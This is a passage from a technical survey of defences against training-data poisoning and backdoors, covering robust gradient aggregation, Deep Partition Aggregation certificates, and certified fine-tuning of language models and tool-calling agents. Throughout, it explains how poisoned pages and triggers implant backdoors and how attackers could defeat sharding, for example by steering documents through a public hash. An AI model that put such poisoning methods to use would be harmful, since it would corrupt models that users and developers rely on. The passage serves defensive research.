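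Keeping each source's documents on one worker could restore the clean majority, but it raises ζ² and makes an honest worker with unusual text look like an attacker. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that when some workers have false labels and the honest workers' data differ enough, the plain mean has a smaller error than the robust rules they study, both in theory and in experiments with up to 10% of workers poisoned. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) tests training without a central server and reports that geometric-median rules beat averaging-based ones when workers' data differ mildly, but that both fail when the data differ extremely.

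### Why more parameters can help the attacker

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that a geometric median can fail even with a large clean majority. The result concerns linear and logistic regression, two simple models that predict from a weighted sum of input features. Suppose the training set has H honest and r poisoned data points, and the server takes the geometric median of the gradients of all the individual points. If the model has at least

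d ≥ 169H²/r²

parameters, the attacker can pick any model they like and, with high probability, choose poisoned points that make it a resting point of training, where the aggregated gradient is zero.

This is because honest gradients pull the median in nearly random directions. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so honest pulls of length 1 have an average of length at most 12/√d. Allowing for chance, the sum of all H pulls has length at most about 13H/√d. The attacker picks points that the target model already fits perfectly, so their gradients at that model are zero. Each such point can hold the median at zero against a pull of up to 1, so r of them can resist a pull of up to r. The attack works if 13H/√d ≤ r, and squaring this gives the formula.

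For linear regression, poisoned points are easy to make. The attacker draws their features from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels the points with the target model's predictions, so a defender cannot identify them from their features alone.

At one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. For 13 billion parameters, the formula gives r/H = 13/√(13 billion), or about 0.011%.

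The 0.011% figure does not apply to a 13-billion-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network used for language models. The theorem covers only linear models whose honest features are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction, and text features are far from isotropic. Even for a linear model of this size, the figure requires at least 6,272·d·ln d honest points, or about 1.9 quadrillion. If the number of honest points, H, is smaller, Hoang shows that 728√(H ln d) poisoned points are enough. For 260 million honest pages, that is 57 million poisoned pages, or 22% of H. The theorem also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's model after reaching it, not that training would reach it.

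In experiments, the damage was worse than these numbers would lead one to expect, at least for linear models. With 5,000 honest points and a coordinate-wise median, poisoning fewer than 1% of the gradients seriously damaged a logistic regression with 1,000 parameters. The best model size fell as the number of poisoned gradients rose. These attacks sent false gradients directly and scaled them up a thousandfold, so they were stronger than what a web page could achieve in a neural network.

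Averaging within shards should help, because an average of m honest gradients points more reliably in the right direction than a single one. Hoang conjectures that when each source supplies m points and the server takes a median over sources, the parameter threshold rises by a factor of about m. The share of bad sources an attacker needs would then rise by a factor of √m, or about 22 for m = 500. Hoang could not prove this, and expects general results for neural networks to be very hard to obtain.

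### Decentralised language-model training

Robust aggregation matters most in practice when strangers contribute the computing power. Recent work on medians in this setting is mostly small-scale or about the protocol. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tests a coordinate-wise median on a linear-type classifier with 10% to 20% of machines Byzantine, and finds that the error keeps falling during training. *Giskard* (2026) computes a coordinate-wise median of many parties' values without revealing them. It repeatedly counts how many values lie below a trial number, and each dishonest party can change that count by at most one.

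*FedEAT* (2025) takes the geometric median of federated clients' language model parameters, and reports that this is more robust to malicious or noisy clients than simple averaging. But no large pretraining run appears to have used a median of gradients for its updates.

The open-participation runs filter the contributors and then average the remaining updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced a scoring system called Gauntlet and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, combining the updates of the 15 best-scoring participants in each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trains for 30 steps on assigned text and submits the resulting change to the model. A validator checks whether the change lowers the model's error on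 small samples of data, and whether it lowers error more on the assigned text than on other text, as it should if the participant did the work.

The median has only a minor part in this system, which rescales updates relative to their median length before averaging them, so that no participant can dominate by sending a huge one. This limits an update's size but not its direction. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, so open participation can produce a competitive model.

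Some decentralised systems cannot use a median of whole-model gradients because the model is too large for one participant's machine. Different machines hold different layers and pass intermediate results along a chain. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, point out that robust aggregation does not apply to these exchanges. They instead place trusted checkers between the layers to compare each signal with a running average of earlier ones. They used this method to train models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers. The checks caught strong attacks more often than weak ones.

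All these checks target dishonest participants, but honest participants can also train on poisoned web pages. Covenant-72B's main training text came from DCLM, a public web corpus. If DCLM contained poisoned pages, an honest participant could be assigned some and train on them. The resulting update would probably pass Gauntlet's tests because it would still lower the error on ordinary text.

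## Deep Partition Aggregation: a vote among models trained on separate shards

The gradient methods train a single model on all the shards, so any poison that gets past the median ends up in that model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead trains a separate model on each shard and combines only the models' answers. This restores the counting argument behind median-of-means, because each document can affect only one shard's result.

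They designed the method for image classifiers, where a labelled image takes the place of a document. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, gives each training example a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the example's shard. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard with a deterministic procedure, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
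3. Every shard model classifies the test input, and the label with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list.

### One change, one vote

The proof of the certificate compares two training sets that differ by r insertions and removals. The hash places each inserted or removed document in one shard, so at least k − r shards have the same contents in both sets. Identical shards produce identical models, which cast identical votes, so at most r votes differ. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the leading label and the runner-up by at most two, so the leader still wins if the gap was larger than 2r.

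With v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for a rival, the certified radius against that rival is

⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius for the input is the smallest such value over all rivals.

Suppose 25 shard models cast 18 votes for one label, 5 for another and 2 for other labels. The gap is 13, so the radius is six. Six changed votes could reduce the lead to 12 against 11, and a seventh could reverse it. If the vote had been 17 to 5, six changes could produce a tie at 11, and the radius would be six or five depending on which label wins ties. Even a unanimous vote of 25 models has a radius of 12, the largest r that satisfies the condition k > 2r.

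A "change" here means one insertion or one removal. Rewriting a document counts as two changes, because the old text leaves one shard and the new text may go into another. A radius of six therefore covers six new documents or three rewritten ones.

### What the certificate assumes about a touched shard

The certificate assumes that an attacker who alters a shard at all flips its model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the smallest number of training labels an attacker would have to change to flip each shard model's vote. It then finds the set of shards that would reverse the overall result with the fewest changed labels. If flipping each shard model's vote in the example took three changed labels, reversing the overall result would take 21 changed labels across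 seven shards, and the certified radius would rise from 6 to 20.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues, using 10 shards, certified the median test image against up to 26.5% more label changes than the standard certificate did with 1,000 shards. However, their method covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has a known mathematical solution.

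### The original results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's last column gives the number of insertions or removals against which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified label.

| Dataset | Shards (k) | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
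|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

In 2020, these were among the first certificates against an attacker who could add or remove arbitrary training images. The best MNIST figure, 509, is 0.85% of the 60,000 training images, and the best CIFAR-10 figure, nine, is 0.018% of the 50,000 training images.

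More shards raise the highest possible radius, k/2, but they also leave each model with less data. Digits are easy enough that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and the wrong votes are scattered widely enough for the right label to win. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 raised the highest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the radius that half the images reached fell from nine to five because the shard models disagreed more. (The loss of accuracy is also severe on ImageNet, a larger image collection.)

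### What the proof requires

The proof relies on four things: assignment by the example alone, deterministic training, nothing learned from the whole dataset, and a vote margin.

An example's shard must depend only on the example itself. Suppose a developer instead assigns documents to shards in file order, the first to shard 1, the second to shard 2, and so on. An attacker who inserts one page at the top of the file pushes every later document into the next shard. This changes all k shards, so the certificate no longer holds.

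In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that the assignment to shards can also use data the developer knows to be clean. They study networks of linked items in which an attacker may change items' labels but not their features. They assign each label to a shard by hashing the item's features with MD5, a standard hash function with random-looking output. Changing a label therefore cannot move it to another shard, so it counts as one change instead of two.

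Deterministic training matters because the proof compares the developer's training run with a hypothetical run on different data. If chance affected training, the model trained on an untouched shard could vote differently in the second run. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They give each shard its own seed, which made the vote more accurate in most of their tests. Models that shared a seed seemed to make more of the same mistakes, even with no training images in common.

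The ban on learning anything from the whole dataset is easy to break by accident. Levine and Feizi adapted training code that rescaled images using constants computed from the full training set. One poisoned image could have shifted those constants and altered every shard model, so they computed separate constants for each shard. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026), which uses a similar vote to infer programs from examples, warns that if the system drew its building blocks from all the examples, one corrupted example could affect several groups and void the certificate. Corpus-wide steps in language-model training, such as building a tokeniser, carry the same risk.

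Sharing data among the shard models does not weaken the defence if the attacker cannot change those data. In a second version of the method, Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can alter labels but not images, so all the shard models can use visual features learned from the complete set of unlabelled images. With 1,000 shards, this version certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels.

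The margin varies from input to input. The same 25 shard models may vote unanimously on one input and split 13 to 12 on the next, which gives radii of 12 and 0. A developer therefore has to count the votes for each input before claiming any protection for it.

### Why the data need not be clean or independent

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that this kind of certificate does not assume clean training data. Although the theorem usually starts with a clean dataset that an attacker then poisons, its proof only compares two datasets and works in either direction. One can therefore be the data the developer has, and the other the same data with the poison removed.

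A developer who trains on possibly poisoned data and sees a vote of 18 to 5 can therefore conclude that clean data would have given the same answer, provided the data contain at most six poisoned documents. If there are more than six, the certificate does not guarantee this. Thirty poisoned documents could have created the 18-to-5 margin, and the certificate would then only establish that another six changes could not change the winning answer.

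The same reasoning covers backdoors, assuming the trigger does not work on models trained without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. When an input contains the trigger, a certified vote matches the vote that clean models would have given on that input, so the attack fails.

Median-of-means needs the clean documents to be independent so that most of the clean shard means will be accurate. Deep Partition Aggregation does not need independence, because the developer can count how many shard models agree instead of predicting it. Gosch and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for dependent data points, as long as no potentially poisoned point affects which shard another point is assigned to. Dependence can still reduce accuracy, because if the clean documents share an error, most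 of the shard models may learn it, and the guarantee will then apply to a wrong answer.

As with median-of-means, only the number of shards containing poisoned documents matters, however those documents are related. The 18-to-5 vote cannot be reversed by a thousand poisoned pages if they all fall in six shards, but it might be reversed by seven pages in seven different shards.

### Exact copies and near copies

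Hashing by content sends identical documents to the same shard. In the earlier example of a poisoned page on 14 websites and a corpus in 25 shards, 14 identical texts would therefore affect one shard and change at most one vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proves a bound for a related method. The bound depends on the number of distinct groups that the changed documents fall into, and identical copies all fall into one group.

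A one-character difference between copies removes this protection. If each website adds its own date or header, a hash like MD5 sends the 14 versions to unrelated shards. They then reach about 11 of the 25 shards on average, well above the certified limit of six. Assigning documents by their position in the file would scatter even identical copies just as widely.

Removing headers and punctuation before hashing would put some near copies in the same shard. Grouping the whole corpus by similarity would keep more of them together, but it would break the rule that a document's shard depends on that document alone. For example, one new page that resembled two groups could merge them and move thousands of documents to different shards.

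MinHash, a common tool for finding near duplicates, could get around this problem. It hashes every short word sequence in a document and keeps the smallest hash, which could then determine the document's shard. The chance that two documents have the same smallest hash equals the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word page alters five of its 996 five-word sequences, so the two versions would go to the same shard about 99% of the time. An attacker who reworded the whole page could still spread the versions across shards.

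### Whether an attacker can choose the shards

With the pixel-sum hash, an attacker can move an image to the next shard by making one pixel one unit brighter. Wang and Feizi report that this has led some researchers to assume, wrongly, that attackers can easily target particular shards in any defence of this kind. They regard the pixel sum as a convenience for research and propose a hash that multiplies each pixel value by a random weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. In their ImageNet experiments they used two independent sets of weights, and the chance that any two of the 1.28 million training images would get the same pair of hash values was about 10⁻¹⁷.

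The random weights hinder an attacker only if they are secret. With any public hash, however well it scrambles its input, an attacker can add a random word to a page, compute its shard, and try again until the page lands in the intended shard. This takes about 25 attempts with 25 shards. A developer working with text could prevent this with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret number into the calculation, and could choose the key after collecting the documents.

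Secrecy does not change the certified radius, which already assumes that every poisoned document lands where it does the most damage. But it can force a real attacker to use many more poisoned documents. Suppose each shard model in the 18-to-5 example flips only after ten poisoned documents reach its shard. An attacker who can choose the shards needs 70 documents to flip seven of them. With random placement, the attacker would need more than 200 on average, because many would land in shards that never reach ten or whose models already vote for the attacker's label.

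### Bagging, Finite Aggregation and Run-off Election

Bagging, an older technique for combining models, trains each one on a random sample of the data, so an example may appear in several samples or in none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a certificate for it. If each sample consists of m random draws from n examples, r of them poisoned, a sample contains no poison with probability (1 − r/n)^m. An attacker who modifies r examples cannot change the result if the gap between the top two labels' shares of the vote exceeds

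2(1 − (1 − r/n)^m).

If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training examples are poisoned and each model trains on a sample of 100 examples, the required gap is about 31 percentage points. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way and certified a correct label for 91.1% of test images. No larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about how the models learn.

The vote shares in the formula are averages over every possible sample, which a developer can only estimate from the models they train. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that these chances add up as a deployed system handles more inputs. They also report that Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned examples, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40%. The comparison is not exact, because the certificates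 for random sampling cover a somewhat broader range of attacks.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with hashes, which limits how many samples any one example can enter and removes the chance of error. It also certifies many outputs together. The usual certificate considers each input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poisoned documents for each one. A real attacker has to use the same set for all inputs, so counting the individually certified outputs understates how many would survive a single attack.

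Finite Aggregation, introduced by Wang and colleagues, deliberately puts each example in several training sets. It splits the data into kd small groups and sends each group to d of kd models, so every model still sees about 1/k of the data. This can reduce the damage one document does. Suppose six shard models cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned document could change a cat vote to dog, leaving cat and dog tied with two votes each. With d = 2, there are 12 models, and the corresponding vote is six for cat and two for each of the others. If every group goes to two models that disagree, one document can change at most one cat vote, so cat still wins by at least five votes to four.

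Wang and colleagues found that this raised the share of test images with a correct, certified label by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, but those gains required 32 times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) improves the certificate without training any more models. It holds a normal vote first, then a second round between the top two labels. Each shard model then votes for whichever of the two it scored higher, so models that first chose another label also count. If the two remaining models in the 25-shard example scored the leader higher, the second-round vote would be 20 to 5, and reversing it would take eight changes instead of seven.

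But the attacker now has more ways to change the prediction. They can try to push the leader out of the top two, or get a third label into the second round and have it win there. The certificate is therefore the smaller of two numbers, one for each round. Rezaei and colleagues still improved on the basic vote by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and about 3 points on the other two datasets. Accuracy on unpoisoned data fell slightly, because the second round also counts models that had misclassified the input. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

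## What sharding cost and prevented on ImageNet

Levine and Feizi computed their certificates on datasets of at most 60,000 training images. Wang and Feizi ran an early test at a larger scale on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels to make the experiments feasible and split them into 3 to 16 shards. They then compared the shard models' vote with a single model trained on all the data.

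### The loss of accuracy

The single model classified 52.53% of test images correctly. The vote was correct for 35.92% with 3 shards and for 18.29% with 16, which is about a third of the single model's accuracy. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 training images per class, so with 16 shards each model learned a class from about 80.

Top-100 accuracy fell much less. It counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the system's 100 highest-ranked classes. The shard models could probably still tell a dog from a lorry, but had too few examples to tell similar breeds apart.

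### Attacks larger than any certificate

With 16 shards, the certified radius is at most eight, even when the vote is unanimous. Wang and Feizi tested attacks well beyond that limit. One used 32 poisoned images with a large patch as the trigger. Scattered at random, that many images land in about 14 of the 16 shards, so no certificate could cover this attack. Sharding still reduced the attack success rate from 70.27% to 22.51%.

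The reduction was greater for a single-pixel trigger. With 1,281 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the data, the attack succeeded 67.36% of the time against the single model and 0.35% of the time against 16 shards. Each shard held about 80 poisoned images, but the attack almost never changed the predictions of enough shард models to win the vote. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would produce the attacker's class 0.1% of the time.

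However, an attacker can choose the trigger and would have little reason to choose one pixel. Sharding hardly helped against the large patch once 384 images were poisoned, which is only 0.03% of the data, or 24 images per shard. The 16-shard vote also misclassified more than 80% of ordinary test images, so a failed attack does not mean a correct answer.

### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi found that some attacks weaken as the dataset shrinks, even when the poisoned fraction stays the same. They call this "poisoning overfitting" and consider it the main reason that sharding protects more than its certificate guarantees. When poison is scattered across shards, each shard is smaller than the full dataset but has roughly the same poisoned fraction.

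In ordinary overfitting, a model trained on too few examples fits those examples without learning the general pattern behind them. A backdoor is also a pattern that a model has to learn. If a shard contains two patched images, its model can fit both without learning to predict the attacker's class for other images with the patch.

The ImageNet results are broadly consistent with each trigger needing a roughly fixed number of examples. For the large patch, 32 images were enough to backdoor the single model and 24 per shard were enough for the vote, but two per shard were usually too few. For the single pixel, 1,281 were enough and 80 were too few. Souly and colleagues likewise found that the success of poisoning attacks on language models depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on dataset size.

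Sharding divides the clean data and the poison by the same factor. It helps when, as the shards shrink, the models stop learning the trigger before they stop learning the real task. With 16 shards, the one-pixel trigger no longer worked and some of the clean accuracy remained. The large patch, at 384 images, still worked after the vote had lost two-thirds of its accuracy.

Poisoning overfitting was observed in particular attacks, and other attacks may avoid it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. If such an attack worked on shard models, every model trained on a shard with a poisoned example would flip its prediction, and the developer could rely only on the certificate.

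### How many shards a dataset can support

Wang and Feizi estimate the largest useful number of shards as n/n₀, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio. Here n is the size of the dataset and n₀ is the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If a task takes 80,000 images to learn, ImageNet can support 16 shards.

n₀ depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Replacing one model with three trained on separate shards lowered top-1 accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, so for at least a sixth of the test images, a third of ImageNet was too little data for a correct vote. Top-100 accuracy needs fewer examples and so allows more shards. A developer can check whether 16 shards would each have enough data by training one model on a sixteenth of the data before training all 16.

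Accuracy also fell in other work as the number of shards rose. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which uses shards so that deleting someone's data means retraining only one shard's model, reports a larger drop on complex tasks. On network data, Gosch and colleagues saw accuracy drop to just over 20% with 100 shards. They raised it to between 70% and 80%, mostly using 80 shards, by also training the shard models on unlabelled items. When an attacker could poison both the labels and the links between items, the data were so sparse that the researchers could use only about ten shards, which left almost no certified protection against even one change.

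*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that a defence of this kind may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier. The defence may also have to store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no defence trained on n examples, with or without sharding, can tolerate more than about n/n₀ poisoned ones, where n₀ is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learning method needs to get an answer right.

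The formal version concerns a single test input. Here n₀ is the smallest number of clean examples from which some method gives the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any method to chance level on that input by inserting or removing, on average, a number of examples proportional to n/n₀.

The argument for the conjecture involves two possible data sources that differ in only a fraction δ of their examples but have different correct answers on the test input. A learner needs about 1/δ examples before it is likely to see one that distinguishes the sources, so n₀ is about 1/δ. An attacker can make a dataset from one source look exactly like a dataset from the other by changing about δn, or n/n₀, examples, so no method can do well on both. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three idealised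 tasks, but not in general.

If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer can give each shard n₀ examples, just enough to learn from, which makes n/n₀ shards. If the correct answer leads by half of all the votes, the certified radius is about a quarter of n/n₀. This is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit, though that factor can matter a great deal in practice.

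It would also follow that the way to strengthen a sharded defence is to find methods that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with a standard set of image distortions, which effectively gives each shard model more varied examples. Their models matched the original ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on the traffic signs. The researchers then used smaller shards, and more of them, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned images the defence could certify against on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

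### Theorems and later corrections

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit for yes-or-no tasks in which some rule from a known class is always right. If an attacker can replace a fraction α of the training examples to make the model misclassify one chosen input, the lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is proportional to α times the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is a measure of the class's complexity, defined as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

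With r poisoned examples, a vote among about 7r shard models achieves this rate. For 250 poisoned examples, that is about 1,750 shards.

In most real data, no rule is always right. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attack can then add an error of about the square root of the product of α and the VC dimension. With α = 0.1% and a VC dimension of 10, ignoring constants, the error rises from 1% to 10%. Only a randomised method can guarantee this limit. The paper's method picks one rule at random, favouring rules with few training errors, and does not use shards. Deep Partition Aggregation is deterministic, so it cannot offer the same guarantee on noisy data. This does not refute the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns predicting the most likely label, not the label a noisy test example happens to have.

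In both the conjecture and these theorems, the attacker can concentrate on one test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this overestimates the damage from attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because the same poisoned examples may not be able to cause errors on many test inputs at once. In one case it discusses, a sharded defence has a certified accuracy of 0% when 1% of the data is poisoned, but an actual attack that poisons 3% leaves accuracy at about 90%.

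Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether a developer needs many shards. They report that 10 shards did better than 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and that on MNIST the median certificate covered 356 changed labels with 12 shards but only 82 with 1,200. In several tests, a single unsharded model had higher certified accuracy than the vote across shards.

The models behind these results were trained with a strong limit on how closely they could fit the data, so a few false labels could not easily change their predictions. When that limit was weak, more shards helped. The results suggest that, at least against false labels, sharding is most useful when one poisoned example could flip the prediction of the model trained on it, and may do harm when the model is already robust.

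### The loss of rare knowledge

Wang and colleagues prove their conjecture for tasks including pure memorisation, where knowing one answer doesn't help with any other. Rare facts are often like this. If a fact appears on one page in a million, a model needs about a million pages to learn it, and a corpus of 260 million pages mentions it about 260 times. An attacker who can change roughly 260 pages can defeat any defence that learns the fact only from the corpus.

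Voting across shards can discard a rare fact even without an attacker. Suppose five pages contain a little-known true fact and the corpus is split into 16 shards. At most five shard models can learn it. If the other 11 all repeat a common misconception, the fact loses 11 to 5, though it may still win if their answers are scattered. A false claim on five poisoned pages would be outvoted in the same way, because the vote depends only on how many shard models give each answer, not on whether the answer is true.

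*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may need to memorise individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy, since many datasets have a long tail of rare cases. It counts an example as memorised if a model trained with it gets it right and a model trained without it probably would not. No defence, sharded or not, can give an answer that depends on a single document in this way a certified radius of one or more, because removing that document changes the answer. More generally, no defence can certify an answer against r changes if removing r documents would change it.

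Sharding can also lose facts that are only moderately rare. A fact on 160 pages would appear about ten times in each of 16 shards, which may be too few for any shard model to learn it. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), recent studies find that performance falls non-linearly as knowledge becomes rarer in the training data. A moderate number of shards could therefore lower performance a little on common knowledge and a great deal on uncommon knowledge.

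Halder and colleagues analyse a similar tradeoff in a simplified regression model, where the developer limits poison by clipping extreme values at a level τ. Clipping also discards some of the true signal, because rare examples carry part of it. In one case of their formula, clipping adds an error of about 1/τ and the remaining poison adds about ατ. Lowering τ reduces the error from poison but increases the error from clipping. Their sum is smallest when τ = 1/√α, where each is √α, the same rate as for median-of-means.

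These losses can mean worse service for people who are poorly represented in the training data. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo et al., 2022) evaluates several poisoning defences and finds that many gain robustness by treating some groups less fairly. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) studies a privacy method in which several models vote on the labels used to train a final model, and finds that the number of voting models directly affects the accuracy gaps between groups.

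## Certified fine-tuning of language models on up to 500 shards

Fine-tuning partly avoids the data shortage that hurt the ImageNet models. Each shard model starts from the same pretrained language model, which has already learned grammar and much else, so it only has to learn the new task from its shard. Ghitu and Wicker certified models fine-tuned this way on up to 500 shards of 100 training examples each. They first had to extend Deep Partition Aggregation from single labels to text.

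### From one label to a whole answer

A developer can certify a classifier by counting votes once, because it outputs a single label. A language model outputs a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. Suppose the shard models' vote on the fifth token of an answer, given the first four, has a certified radius of ten poisoned documents. If three poisoned documents can change the first token, the models vote on the fifth token given different preceding text, and that radius no longer applies.

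Treating the whole answer as a single label instead would leave few answers with a large enough lead in the vote to certify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, and shard models that agree on the substance will rarely agree on every word, so their votes would be split among many answers.

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. An answer is stable if no attacker who makes up to r changes to the training data can alter any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attacker can make the system produce a harmful output that the developer specifies in advance. Suppose a user asks how to free disk space, and poisoning changes the answer from "You can delete temporary files" to "Delete temporary files". The answer is not stable, but the change is harmless. A validity certificate would allow that change but rule out, for example, a command that erases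 the whole disk.

Validity is closer to what most developers want, but it covers only the outputs they list. An attacker who gets the model to give the same harmful advice in other words has not violated the certificate.

### Targeted Partition Aggregation

For the stability of one token, the ordinary vote-margin certificate is enough. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation, which finds the fewest votes an attacker would have to change to make one chosen token win. Suppose 25 shard models are choosing an agent's next action, and the attacker wants "delete":

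| Votes changed | read | search | copy | delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

The attack that needs the fewest changes always moves a vote from the leading action to "delete". After one change, "read" and "search" are tied, so the attacker then has to reduce both. Five changes produce a three-way tie at seven votes each, and a sixth makes "delete" win. If "delete" loses ties, its certified radius is five.

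The stability radius of the same vote is zero, because one changed vote could put "search" ahead of "read" by 10 to 9. Comparing "delete" with the leader alone, as the ordinary certificate does, would give a radius of four, which is too low because "delete" also has to overtake "search".

In general, an attacker who changes x votes can raise a target from v votes to v + x. To win outright, every other token must end with at most v + x − 1. The attack is possible only if the votes above that level number no more than x:

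Σ max(0, vᵢ − (v + x − 1)) ≤ x,

where the sum runs over the other tokens and vᵢ is the number of votes each one has. The smallest x that satisfies this is the cost of the attack. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each poisoned document counts as one changed vote.

### Voting by token and by phrase

To certify a longer answer, the shard models can vote one token at a time. They vote on the first token, append the winner to the text, and then vote on the second. The radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius among its tokens. If three tokens have radii of 9, 4 and 12, an attacker with four changes cannot alter the first token, so the second vote follows the same text as before. The attacker therefore cannot alter the second token either, and the same reasoning applies to the third.

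For each token in a harmful phrase, the developer gives the models the prompt plus the preceding part of the phrase and calculates how many training-data changes it would take to make that token win. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest radius, which is safe but more cautious than necessary, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win at every position. The largest radius therefore applies to the phrase as a whole. If the four tokens of a phrase have radii of 3, 6, 9 and 5, nine changes are not enough to produce it at that point in the answer.

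Voting by token is slow because no model can continue until all of them have voted. In the phrase version, each model writes several tokens on its own, and the vote is on complete phrases. For validity checks, five-token phrases require a fifth as many rounds of prompting. However, votes on phrases are more likely to split. If 13 of 25 models write "open the file" and 12 write "open that file", the phrase vote has a radius of zero, even though all 25 models agree on "open".

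In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from voting by token. Later phrases were more robust, apparently because the models tended to produce stock refusals, such as an apology for being unable to help. Ghitu and Wicker add that this tendency grows as shards get smaller. A long answer may therefore be certified because it has little content.

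### Choosing tools with 500 shard models

The largest test trained agents to call software tools, using data from *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 1.5 million examples of a language model using tools to carry out a task. Ghitu and Wicker kept the 50,000 examples for the 150 most common tools and divided them into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, separately on each shard. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

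The harmful outputs in this test were calls to any other valid tool. A validity certificate suits this case well because the list of tools is finite and the developer can check every one. The median radius was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training data. With 500 votes the radius cannot exceed 250, so nearly all the shard models must have chosen the same tool for at least half the requests.

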